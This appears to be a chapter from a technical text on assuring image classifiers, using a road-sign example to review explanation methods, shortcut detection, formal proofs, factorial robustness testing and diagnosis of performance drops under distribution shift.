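In another study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The flaw affected every prediction, so the study shows that people can recognise a pervasive shortcut but doesn't test whether they would find a rare one.

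### Averaging the attributions

Averaging replaces thousands of explanations with one score per feature, but the average can mislead when opposite effects cancel. Suppose a bright sky behind the sign raises the confidence in "30" by 0.4 in half of the photographs and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half. The average is zero, as if the sky had no effect. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.4, which shows that the sky matters but not when it raises or lowers the confidence.

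Taking absolute values doesn't solve the problem of rare rules. A sticker that adds 0.8 in 1% of photographs averages 0.008, so a harmless feature that adds 0.02 in every photograph ranks well above it.

For this reason, Lundberg and colleagues computed exact SHAP values for whole datasets and looked for patterns among the individual explanations as well as at averages. One dataset contained 79 features for each of 14,407 Americans, and the model predicted their risk of death over 20 years. The individual values revealed risk factors that had a large effect on few people. The researchers also separated a feature's own effect from its interactions. In the sticker example, the digits alone add 0.40 and the sticker alone adds 0.30, but together they add 0.80. Ordinary SHAP values give half of the extra 0.10 to each, which hides the interaction.

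Even exact SHAP values can reveal a rare pattern only if the dataset includes examples of it. A pattern among SHAP values describes how SHAP divides the model's output among the input features, which does not always match how the output would change if a feature changed.

### Merging local rules into global ones

A set of rules makes a stronger statement than a list of important features because it predicts what the model will do. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, start with one "if–then" rule for each explained decision and merge the rules step by step:

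1. Sort the pairs of rule sets by similarity.
2. Merge the most similar pair, using a random batch of data to compare how well the rules match the model.
3. Keep the merged set if it scores at least as well on a criterion that rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Otherwise try the next pair.
4. Repeat until no merge helps, then filter out the weaker rules.

The method merges rules with the same outcome into a more general rule. For example, "deny if the applicant is at least 50 and an office clerk" and "deny if the applicant is at least 40" become "deny if the applicant is at least 40". When rules have different outcomes, it keeps the more faithful one and narrows the other.

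Setzu and colleagues reduced 1,515 local rules for a random forest to six on COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend. The six rules matched the model's predictions on 86% of new cases. This agreement, called fidelity, directly tests whether explanations of old cases predict behaviour on new ones. Fidelity was 75 to 77% for a neural network on the same data, and about 91%, with ten rules, for a neural network that predicted incomes.

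Fidelity can be turned into a safety claim, though a weak one. The model can err only where the rules err or where the model departs from them, so

model's error rate ≤ rules' error rate + (1 − fidelity).

Even if someone proved the six rules perfect, a fidelity of 86% would show only that the model's error rate is at most 14%. Testing the model directly would give a much tighter bound.

The six rules are also less clear than their small number suggests. Three of them are special cases of another rule that predicts the same outcome. Rules can also conflict. For example, a man of 30 with five previous offences and a short time in prison satisfies both a rule that predicts reoffending and one that predicts the opposite. When rules conflict, the more accurate one applies.

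Narrowing a rule can exclude cases it should still cover. In an example from Setzu and colleagues, a rule for unemployed applicants takes priority over one that accepts managers who are at least 20 and ask for more than 8,000. Nobody in this data is both unemployed and a manager, but the procedure still narrows the second rule to managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for 8,000 to 10,000, so it no longer covers a manager of 40 who asks for 20,000. The scoring step may reject such a merge, but it checks merges on batches of 128 cases, and a batch has a 28% chance of containing no case from a given 1% of inputs.

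Merging therefore tends to remove the rare rules that an assessor needs to find. A rule set could agree with the sign classifier on 99% of photographs and still omit the sticker. *CFIRE* (2025), a later method for tabular data, builds its rules from sets of features that often appear together in explanations, which also favours common patterns. Its evaluation used 50 accurate models per task to check that it works equally well on models that solve the task in different ways. *CFIRE* also notes that different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, so the global rules depend on the method that produced the local ones.

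### Clustering explanations to find odd strategies

Clustering keeps unusual explanations separate instead of averaging or merging them with the others. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* to study classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

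Their best-known example is an older type of image classifier that recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. The researchers explained its decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each part contributed. This produces a heatmap of the pixels that mattered. For some horse photographs, the heatmap was brightest on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Removing it greatly weakened the horse prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. A neural network trained for the same task relied on the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag hardly affected its prediction.

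To search a whole dataset for such cases, the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) measures the similarity of two heatmaps as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
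4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering, which show how clearly the groups are separated, to decide which groups a person should inspect.

SpRAy found four strategies for recognising horses: the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. It also found that the neural network used border padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The developers had added this padding, which was mostly plain blue, to make the aeroplane photographs square. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem.

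These two shortcuts went unnoticed for different reasons. Nobody had looked at heatmaps of the horse photographs, although ten chosen at random would have had an 89% chance of including a tagged one. People had looked at the aeroplane heatmaps but had not recognised the shortcut in them. Clustering helped there by putting many similar heatmaps side by side.

The sticker would be harder to find. A rule that applies to 1% of 300 photographs produces three heatmaps, hardly enough to form a cluster. Heatmaps also show which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features in those parts mattered. The copyright tag formed two clusters because its position depended on the shape of the picture, so the heatmaps for a sticker that appears in many positions could be scattered across several clusters. An absence of suspicious clusters is therefore weak evidence that a model has no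 shortcuts. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes three packages that compute explanations, analyse them and display the results, but a person still has to judge whether a strategy is legitimate.

### What an attribution leaves open

All of these methods assume that the local explanations are informative. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that common kinds of attribution can give no information about how a model responds to a change. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions for an input sum to the model's output minus its average output over a chosen baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients,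 another popular method, have both properties.

A model with one input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, shows the problem. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average output. At x = 0, the models f(x) = x, f(x) = −x and f(x) = 0 all output 0 and have an average output of 0, so each attribution is 0. Yet a small increase in x raises the output of f(x) = x, lowers that of f(x) = −x and has no effect on f(x) = 0.

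Bilodeau and colleagues prove that something similar can happen at any point, provided that the baseline includes inputs away from that point and that the models are flexible enough, as neural networks are. One can hold a model's behaviour near the point fixed and still give the feature any attribution at all, by changing the model elsewhere. As a result, any test that uses only the attribution satisfies

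specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than guessing. If a test detects dependence on the sticker with at least 90% probability in every model that has it, the test must also raise false alarms at least 90% of the time for some model that does not.

This result describes the worst case over all possible models, and training might never produce such models. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions predicted how the output changed when one feature changed. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed close to chance. But the image tests changed single pixels, so they don't show that heatmaps would fail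 to locate something as large as a copyright tag.

The theorem concerns one attribution at one point, and SHAP values at many points contain more information. For a model with a single input, the difference between the SHAP values at two points equals the difference between the model's outputs at those points. But the assessor could have learned that difference by running the model at both points.

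Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which you decide what you want to know, then change the input and observe the output. In one of their examples, ten pixels contain a watermark, and the output cannot change faster than the input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so you need to start with a specific suspicion about a few features, which explanations can supply.

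Suppose a heatmap highlights the sticker. The assessor can paste stickers onto 3,000 random photographs from the operational profile and count how many answers change. If none do, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that such a sticker changes the answer on fewer than 0.1% of photographs. This claim is global to the extent that the pasted stickers resemble real ones, and it doesn't depend on whether the heatmap was accurate.

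*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If the ring and the digits nearly always appear together, one trained version of the classifier may rely more on the ring, and another, equally accurate version more on the digits. A ranking that stays the same for both versions must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features unordered. The proof, which was checked by computer, assumes only that such pairs of models exist. A developer who retrains the sign classifier therefore cannot assume that the old ranking still applies.

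### Which features can matter at all

Some explanations come with a logical guarantee. A set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is a global sufficient reason if this holds for every input, so the features outside the set never affect the decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies how hard it is to find the smallest such sets.

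| Model | Smallest set for one input | Smallest set for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

A computer can solve polynomial-time problems quickly even when they are large. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

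Surprisingly, the global question is easier for trees and neural networks, because it has only one minimal answer. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a job or savings. For an applicant with both, either one alone is a sufficient reason, so this decision has two minimal reasons. But only one minimal set of features works for every applicant, and it contains both the job and the savings. In general, the number of minimal reasons for one decision can grow exponentially with the number of features.

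Bassan and colleagues also show that one input is enough to prove that a feature belongs in the global set, if changing that feature alone changes the model's answer. Proving that a feature never matters requires ruling out such a change for every input. A formal verifier can do this for a neural network one feature at a time, but each check may take exponential time.

This could be useful for a medical model if the assessor wants to prove that the model does not use a patient's identification number. It is much less useful for images, because almost every pixel can probably change the sign classifier's answer for some image, even if that image is only static on the boundary between two classes. The global sufficient reason would then contain nearly all 65,536 pixels, which is correct but gives the assessor no information about road signs.

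### Turning an understanding of the mechanism into a proof

Analysts who understand how a network works internally may be able to prove how accurate it is without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer, an internal width of 32, and one attention head, which determines how much each number contributes to the answer. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

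The researchers examined the weights and found a simple mechanism. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest dominates, and the head copies it to the output. Some small components seemed to do nothing useful.

A proof cannot ignore the components that an explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues assume that all of them behave in the most harmful way possible, and count how many inputs the model must still get right. If the explanation is wrong, the resulting bound is low but still true, a guarantee that SHAP and LIME do not provide.

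| Proof | Understanding used | Calculations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None: run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network splits into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | The full mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof shows that if the network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists that combine them. This takes about four million times fewer calculations than brute force and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times fewer calculations than the cubic proof but lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more. Some other short proofs guarantee only about 30% accuracy, or almost none.

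The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but in the worst case to 100. Analysts have to assume the worst case in the proof unless they can explain why the errors cancel. In these networks, replacing one combined matrix with a simple approximation caused little error. When the researchers instead approximated each of its component matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proof guaranteed nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones, but the result would no longer be a proof.

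After retraining, only the calculation has to be repeated for the new weights, because the mathematical argument applies to any network with the same architecture. The researchers repeated the calculation successfully for all 151 networks. The method can also grade explanations. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more accurate description of the network tended to give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose and lists work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further uses of the method.

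For lists of numbers, the researchers could write down both the correct answer and the distribution of inputs, which nobody can yet do for photographs of road signs.

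## Separating the effects of different input perturbations

An assessor has to change the conditions one by one and together to find out how much of the sign classifier's loss of accuracy is due to fog, and whether fog reduces accuracy more at night. A heatmap can lead the assessor to suspect that the classifier performs poorly in fog, but it doesn't measure the effect. Accuracy on a varied set of photographs doesn't isolate the effect of fog either, because it can fall for many reasons at once.

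Suppose the assessor takes one set of photographs and tests the classifier on them with artificial fog, low light, both or neither. These are the shares it reads correctly:

| | Daylight | Low light |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Fog | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Fog alone lowers performance by 0.05, and low light alone lowers it by 0.07. If the losses added up, the two together would lower it by 0.12. They lower it by 0.35, and the difference of 0.23 is the interaction.

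The interaction between fog and low light has little effect on overall accuracy. If 71% of images in use are clear daylight ones, 3% have only fog, 25% have only low light and 1% have both, the classifier is right on 92.8% of images. Without the interaction, it would be right on 93.0%.

The Shapley value, which SHAP uses to divide one output among features, can also divide the loss of 0.35 between the two conditions. Fog adds 0.05 to the loss if it comes first and 0.28 if it comes after low light, so its share is the average, 0.165. Low light adds 0.07 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after fog, so its share is 0.185. As with the digits and the sticker, each share includes half of the interaction, so the shares don't reveal that the conditions interact. A classifier that always lost 0.165 to fog and 0.185 to low light would get the same shares, but removing the fog would help it equally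 by day and at night. Here, removing the fog recovers 0.05 by day and 0.28 at night.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether effects are assumed to add or multiply when there is no interaction. Fog doubles the 5% error rate, and low light multiplies it by 2.4. If the effects multiplied, the error rate with both would be 24%. The observed 40% is 16 percentage points above that, compared with 23 points if the effects are assumed to add. Reporting all four accuracies is therefore safest.

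With three factors there is another trap. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of how instructions about format, persona and urgency affect code written by language models, calculates

I = Y − (Y₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃),

where Y is the score with all three constraints, Y₀ is the score with none, and each Δ is the change that one constraint causes alone. A negative I means that the combination does more harm than the sum of its parts. The study calls I the three-way interaction, but it also includes the interactions of each pair. If a dirty lens cost the classifier a constant 0.04 in all four conditions above, I would be −0.23, all of it from fog and low light. To isolate a three-way interaction, the analyst has to subtract the pairwise ones too.

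### Running a factorial experiment

Statisticians call each condition a factor and each of its settings a level. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW used such experiments for its first system that lets the driver look away, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Adapted to the sign classifier, the procedure is:

1. **List the factors.** Specialists name everything that might affect the output. Benchmarks are an uneven guide, because they typically group image changes by the benchmark's design and not by how images form, as *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out. Following the light from the sign through the air, the lens and the sensor probably leaves fewer gaps. Some factors overlap. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) notes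 that training a model on camera-shake blur also helps it with defocus blur, so a list with both may count one weakness twice.
2. **Choose the levels.** The operational design domain supplies the range for each factor. Two levels are cheapest, but they miss any harm that peaks in between.
3. **Choose the design**, meaning the combinations of levels to test.
4. **Run it.** If every combination uses the same photographs, a difference in accuracy cannot come from a difference in the signs. On a test track, BMW's engineers record the sensor data so that they can replay it through later versions of the software.
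5. **Estimate the effects.** A factor's main effect is the change it causes, averaged over the levels of the other factors. For fog in the example it is a loss of 0.165, which equals the Shapley share because there are only two factors.

The experimental design can determine whether an assessor detects a factor's effect. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a team wants to know what affects the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle intruding into the lane. It tests the intruder's sideways offset (x₁), its angle (x₂), the speed of the team's own car (x₃) and rain (x₄), each at a low level (−1) and a high level (+1). The team first changes one factor at a time, running each of five combinations 20 times. From these 100 runs, it detects effects of only offset and speed. It then runs all 16 combinations six times each. From these 96 runs, it also detects an effect of angle and an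 interaction between angle and speed, and the confidence intervals are about a third narrower.

The researchers generated the results from a formula, so they knew the right answer:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise.

At low speed (x₃ = −1), the two terms that contain the angle add up to −2x₂ + 2x₂ = 0, so the angle has no effect. The one-at-a-time design varied the angle only at this speed. At high speed the same terms add up to −4x₂, so turning the intruder lowers y by 8. The full design gives narrower intervals because every run helps estimate every effect. It estimates each main effect by comparing 48 runs with 48 others, while the one-at-a-time design compares 20 with 20.

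### Designs for ten factors

A full factorial design tests every combination of factors, which is easy with four and harder with ten. The table shows the number of combinations for ten on/off factors.

| Design | Combinations | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 11 | Any interaction |
| Pairwise covering array | 6 | Which factor or pair caused a failure, and some failures that need three factors |
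| Each factor alone and each pair | 56 | Harm that appears only with three or more factors |
| Fractional factorial | 128 | Three-factor interactions, which it can mistake for pairwise ones |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | Effects between the chosen levels, or of factors not on the list |

A pairwise covering array contains every combination of levels for every pair of factors. Six tests are enough for ten on/off factors. One test has every factor off. Each factor is on in three of the other five tests, with a different set of three for each factor, which is possible because there are ten ways to choose three tests out of five. Any two factors are therefore on together at least once, and each is on at least once without the other. But those five tests have an average of six factors on at once, so if the classifier fails on a dark, foggy, blurred image of a dirty sign in the rain, the tester learns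 little about why.

A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the factor combinations in the full design. It relies on what Werling and colleagues call the sparsity of effects, the assumption that a few factors and low-order interactions usually dominate. This assumption is a reasonable basis for saving effort but a weaker one for a safety claim.

Even the full design is practical for digital edits. Running 1,024 combinations on 3,000 photographs takes about three million classifications. Three levels per factor would give 59,049 combinations and about 177 million classifications. On a test track, where each run needs a driver and perhaps artificial rain, even 56 combinations may be too many.

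Statistical noise limits what an assessor can conclude from any design. With a different set of 1,000 photographs in each cell of the fog example, the interaction of 0.23 has a 95% margin of about ±0.04. To reduce the margin to ±0.01, the assessor would need about 18,600 photographs per cell, or fewer if the cells share photographs. An assessor who tests 45 pairs at the 95% level should also expect about two false alarms even if no pair interacts.

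### Measuring which combinations a test set contains

Covering arrays come from ordinary software testing, where they have good empirical support. Kuhn (2024) describes in *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* a study by NIST, the American standards institute, of 15 years of medical device recalls. A single factor caused 65% of the software faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. In several other kinds of software, the researchers never saw a failure that needed more than six factors.

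This pattern may not hold for neural networks. A program fails on a combination of two factors because someone wrote a faulty condition on two variables, but a network mixes all its inputs in every layer. NIST's work on machine learning therefore measures the data instead. Pairwise coverage is the share of all possible combinations of values for pairs of variables that appear in a dataset. In Kuhn's example, four on/off variables form six pairs with four combinations each, or 24 in total. A test set of four cases, 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111, contains 19 of them, so its coverage is 79%. The tester can then collect cases that contain the five missing combinations.

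Such gaps occur in practice. *SCOPE* (2024), a synthetic driving dataset, includes fog by day and rain at night but leaves out fog at night because that combination is less likely. An assessor who used only this dataset would have data for three of the four cells in the fog example but not for the worst one.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, applied the idea to models that detect aircraft in satellite images. Kuhn reports that a model trained on 21,151 images of Southern California did worse on Northern California, but one trained on only 10,849 images of Northern California did not do worse on Southern California. The researchers described each image by 12 features with three levels each. The smaller northern dataset was more varied, since about 12% of its pair combinations never appeared in the southern images, while only 2%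 of the southern combinations were missing from the northern ones.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one pair of datasets and the researchers found it after the fact. Kuhn acknowledges that the link between missing combinations and accuracy needs much more study. Ashmore and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2019, because nobody had shown the practical benefit of a given level of coverage. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) responded to such criticism by using coverage to select difficult test sets and useful training sets, though only for handwritten digits. One image is enough to cover a combination, even if the classifier misreads it. Coverage can therefore show that a test set is missing combinations, but not that the model works on the combinations it includes.

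### Experiments with combined changes

The standard robustness benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies only one kind of corruption to each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather, at five severities to the ImageNet photographs, producing 75 variants of each. The benchmark shows which corruption reduces a model's performance most, but not how corruptions interact.

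In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions, such as blur, inverted colours and rotation by 90 degrees. They then tested the networks on 160 combinations of two to six corruptions, applied in sequence. Accuracy was near its maximum for one corruption, well above chance for two, and rarely above chance for five or six.

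Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a heavily corrupted image may no longer show what it depicts. But neither of the two ordinary training methods reached the ceiling on any pair, even rotation with colour inversion, which destroys no information, so at least part of the loss comes from the networks. The researchers did better with separate modules that each undo one corruption, but this approach requires knowing which corruptions are present. The results also varied considerably between training runs, and the main figures come from the one run of three that the researchers picked as the most instructive. Swirled faces and inverted digits are also very different from road conditions.

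Driving studies use more realistic perturbations. One test scene in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combines heavy cloud, moderate rain and fog, a sun ten degrees below the horizon and a partly hidden stop sign. The perception system detected the sign dangerously late. Because all five factors changed together, that scene alone cannot show which of them delayed detection.

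Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, come closest to the full design. They edited 7,481 street photographs to add fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels, alone, in pairs and in triples. They left out combinations of rain with falling snow, which gave 4,201 settings. They ran three vehicle detectors on every setting and required an F1 score of at least 0.65, where F1 combines missed and false detections and 1 is perfect.

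| Detector | F1, clean | F1, medium fog and lowest light | Settings that meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 (72%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 (54%) |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 (12%) |

The detector that performs best on clean images is the only one that fails at this combination of fog and low light, but it passes in by far the most settings overall. This failure therefore doesn't show that it is the least robust. The ranking depends on which combinations occur in use, and counting settings treats them all as equally common.

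The results also show that testing one factor at a time would miss many failures. A detector fell below the requirement in 5 of 15 cases with a single factor at any level, 19 of 27 with two factors, and 19 of 21 with three. These counts do not prove that the factors interact, because some pairs fail when one of their factors already fails alone, and two moderate losses can add up to push a detector below the requirement.

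Testing all 729 settings of a triple is slow if each test means running a detector on thousands of images. Li and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model that predicts F1 at untested settings, with a margin of uncertainty. They use it to pick the next test that should settle the most doubtful pass-or-fail decisions. On average, 69 tests per triple were enough to find the boundary accurately. But each boundary is specific to one detector, and using another detector's boundary raised the share of wrong decisions from 0.95% to 34.5%.

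All of these figures describe edited photographs. In the fog formula, the share of light that reaches the camera from a distance of d metres is exp(−0.06·s·d), where s is the fog level. At s = 0.5, 22% of the light from a car 50 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 74% from a car 10 metres away. This formula is more realistic than a uniform grey overlay, but it omits effects such as the glow of headlights.

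### DeepCert: finding the level at which a classifier fails

Tests at fixed levels leave gaps between the levels. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, search for the exact level at which each image fails, and for some networks they prove that no lower level does. Their formulas use pixel values from 0 to 1 and a level ε:

- Haze: x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze.
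- Contrast: x′ = (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), cut off at 0 and 1, which makes dark areas darker and bright areas brighter.
- Blur: each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, and ε sets how widely the weights spread.

The haze formula ignores distance. For a cropped road sign this matters little, because the whole sign is about equally far from the camera.

The test-based version uses binary search. It tries ε = 0.5, moves to 0.25 if the classifier fails or 0.75 if it succeeds, and keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002. Paterson and colleagues applied this to six classifiers for seven German speed limits. The classifier that was most accurate on clean images (98.8%) did worse than one of the others when haze exceeded about 0.7 and at most levels of contrast change. They suggest that a car with a haze sensor could switch between models.

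The two best networks classify a plain block of colour as "50". At ε = 1, haze turns the image into such a block, so both networks get 50 signs right even when nothing is visible. This coincidence makes them seem almost immune to haze on those signs.

To get a proof, the researchers give the network and the haze formula to a verifier called Marabou, with ε as an unknown between 0 and some limit p. Marabou either finds a haze level in that range that causes an error or proves that none exists. For a fixed photograph, the formula is linear in ε, so Marabou has to check only a line of images.

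The proof matters because binary search assumes that a classifier which fails at one level also fails at every higher one. This was not true for one CIFAR-10 photograph, which the network misclassified from ε = 0.0723, classified correctly by 0.18 and misclassified again at 0.365. A search that finds an error at 0.5 and a correct answer at 0.25 never tests below 0.25, so testing put the first failure at 0.365. This seems to be rare, since testing and proof agreed on all 30 road signs that the researchers checked on each of two networks. But these were their smallest networks, with accuracies of only 82% and 85%, and the researchers ran the proofs only for haze.

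They also compared haze with ordinary pixel distance on the same images. For one sign, network 1B withstood pixel changes three times as large as network 1A did, but it failed at a haze level of 0.525, while 1A failed at 0.623. A certificate for small pixel changes is therefore a poor guide to which network withstands more haze.

DeepCert treats each condition separately, so like any one-at-a-time design, it can miss interactions between conditions. A joint proof for haze and dimming looks possible. If b is the remaining brightness, the pixel becomes b(1 − ε)x + bεC, which has the form ux + vC with u = b(1 − ε) and v = bε. This is linear in u and v, as are limits such as ε ≤ p and b ≥ 0.5, which become v ≤ p(u + v) and u + v ≥ 0.5. The verifier would have to search an area instead of a line, which would probably take longer.

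### Explaining a fall in performance after the fact

When a component is in service, nobody controls the conditions, and the assessor sees only that the error rate has risen. Sorting the failures by weather may not reveal the cause, because if two conditions always occur together, there are no cases of one without the other to compare.

Several methods start with the broader question of whether the mix of inputs has changed or the relation between inputs and correct outputs has changed. The remedies differ because a changed mix may only require more training examples of the kinds that have become common, while a changed relation can make old examples misleading.

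Suppose a car maker introduces the sign classifier in a new region and records only whether each image shows day or night. In the old region, 10% of images are taken at night, and the error rate is 1% by day and 5% at night, or 1.4% overall. In the new region, half are taken at night, and the error rate is 2% by day and 8% at night, or 5% overall, a rise of 3.6 percentage points.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two regions on the kinds of input they share. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the old and new regions, the shared distribution is proportional to

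p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

In this example, the shared mix is 79% day and 21% night. On this mix, the error rate is 1.8% with the old region's day and night error rates and 3.2% with the new region's. The changed mix accounts for the rises from 1.4% to 1.8% and from 3.2% to 5%, a total of 2.2 points. The remaining 1.4 points, from 1.8% to 3.2%, come from changes within day and within night. For inputs with many features, the researchers train a second classifier to predict which region an example comes from. The examples it cannot place confidently are the shared ones, and they get the most weight.

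Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values instead. They change the mix and the relation in both possible orders and average the results. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a simpler split that always changes the mix first. All three are correct sums, but they give different answers for the same data:

| Method | Points due to the changed mix | Points due to the changed relation |
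|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| *Who experiences large model decay and why?* | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The last method reverses which cause is larger. The two changes interact because the error rate rose more at night and there are now more night images. Each method assigns this interaction differently, so an assessor should not base an argument on a small difference between two such shares.

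A harder problem is that the "changed relation" includes the effects of everything nobody recorded. Suppose the old region had no fog and the new one has fog in 10% of its images, both by day and at night. If the error rate in fog is 11% by day and 35% at night, and the error rates outside fog are unchanged, the overall rates are exactly the observed 2% by day and 8% at night. If the car had recorded fog, the method of Cai and colleagues would have attributed all 3.6 points to the changed mix.

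Cai and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with census data. They trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who has a job, without using education as an input. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people are more educated. Their method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. They knew which variable to add because they had left it out themselves, but an assessor would have to guess.

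Zhang and colleagues' method can divide a drop in performance among many causes, such as changes in age, in vital signs at a given age, or in the outcome for given vital signs. The method assumes that the analyst knows which variables cause which, that the data include all of them, and that their causal mechanisms change independently. Zhang and colleagues show why the causal knowledge is necessary with a model that predicts y as φx. In one world, y causes x and the mean of y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In another, x causes y and the mean of x moves from μ₁ to μ₂. The mean squared error changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both worlds, but the change should be attributed to y in the first and to x in the second. In general, an analyst cannot tell from observational data which world it came from.

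Their method also requires the old data to contain every kind of input found in the new data, because it estimates performance under partly changed conditions by reweighting old examples. If all the old photographs are clear, for example, reweighting them cannot produce an estimate for foggy ones. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the loss on unfamiliar inputs in a separate term. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) describes a related error in methods that train one model per context and swap them. When a model does badly because inputs are unlike its training data, the analyst can mistake this for a changed relation.

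The method of Zhang and colleagues gave useful results on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing many older patients from the data, and tested it in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the loss in performance to age, and adding older patients to the training data then reduced the loss by 36.6%. Removing those patients gave the researchers one known cause to check, but nobody knows the correct shares for the other causes. For tumour images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the loss to changes in the images, not to changes in the relation between image and correct answer. This is expected when pathologists decide the correct answer by looking at the image, and the same should usually be true of road signs.

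Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) divides a drop in performance among individual variables without a causal graph. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* looks for subgroups whose performance fell by more than a set amount, then tests which variables explain the decline. This can reveal a severe loss in a small subgroup that an average would hide, but only if the subgroup is above a minimum size that an expert has to choose.

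Some methods identify the cause of a performance drop by elimination. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), written for credit scoring, checks for a changed mix of borrowers, then for other changes in the inputs, and attributes any remaining drop to degradation of the model. In the fog example, if nobody recorded the weather, this method would wrongly attribute the effect of the fog to degradation of the classifier.

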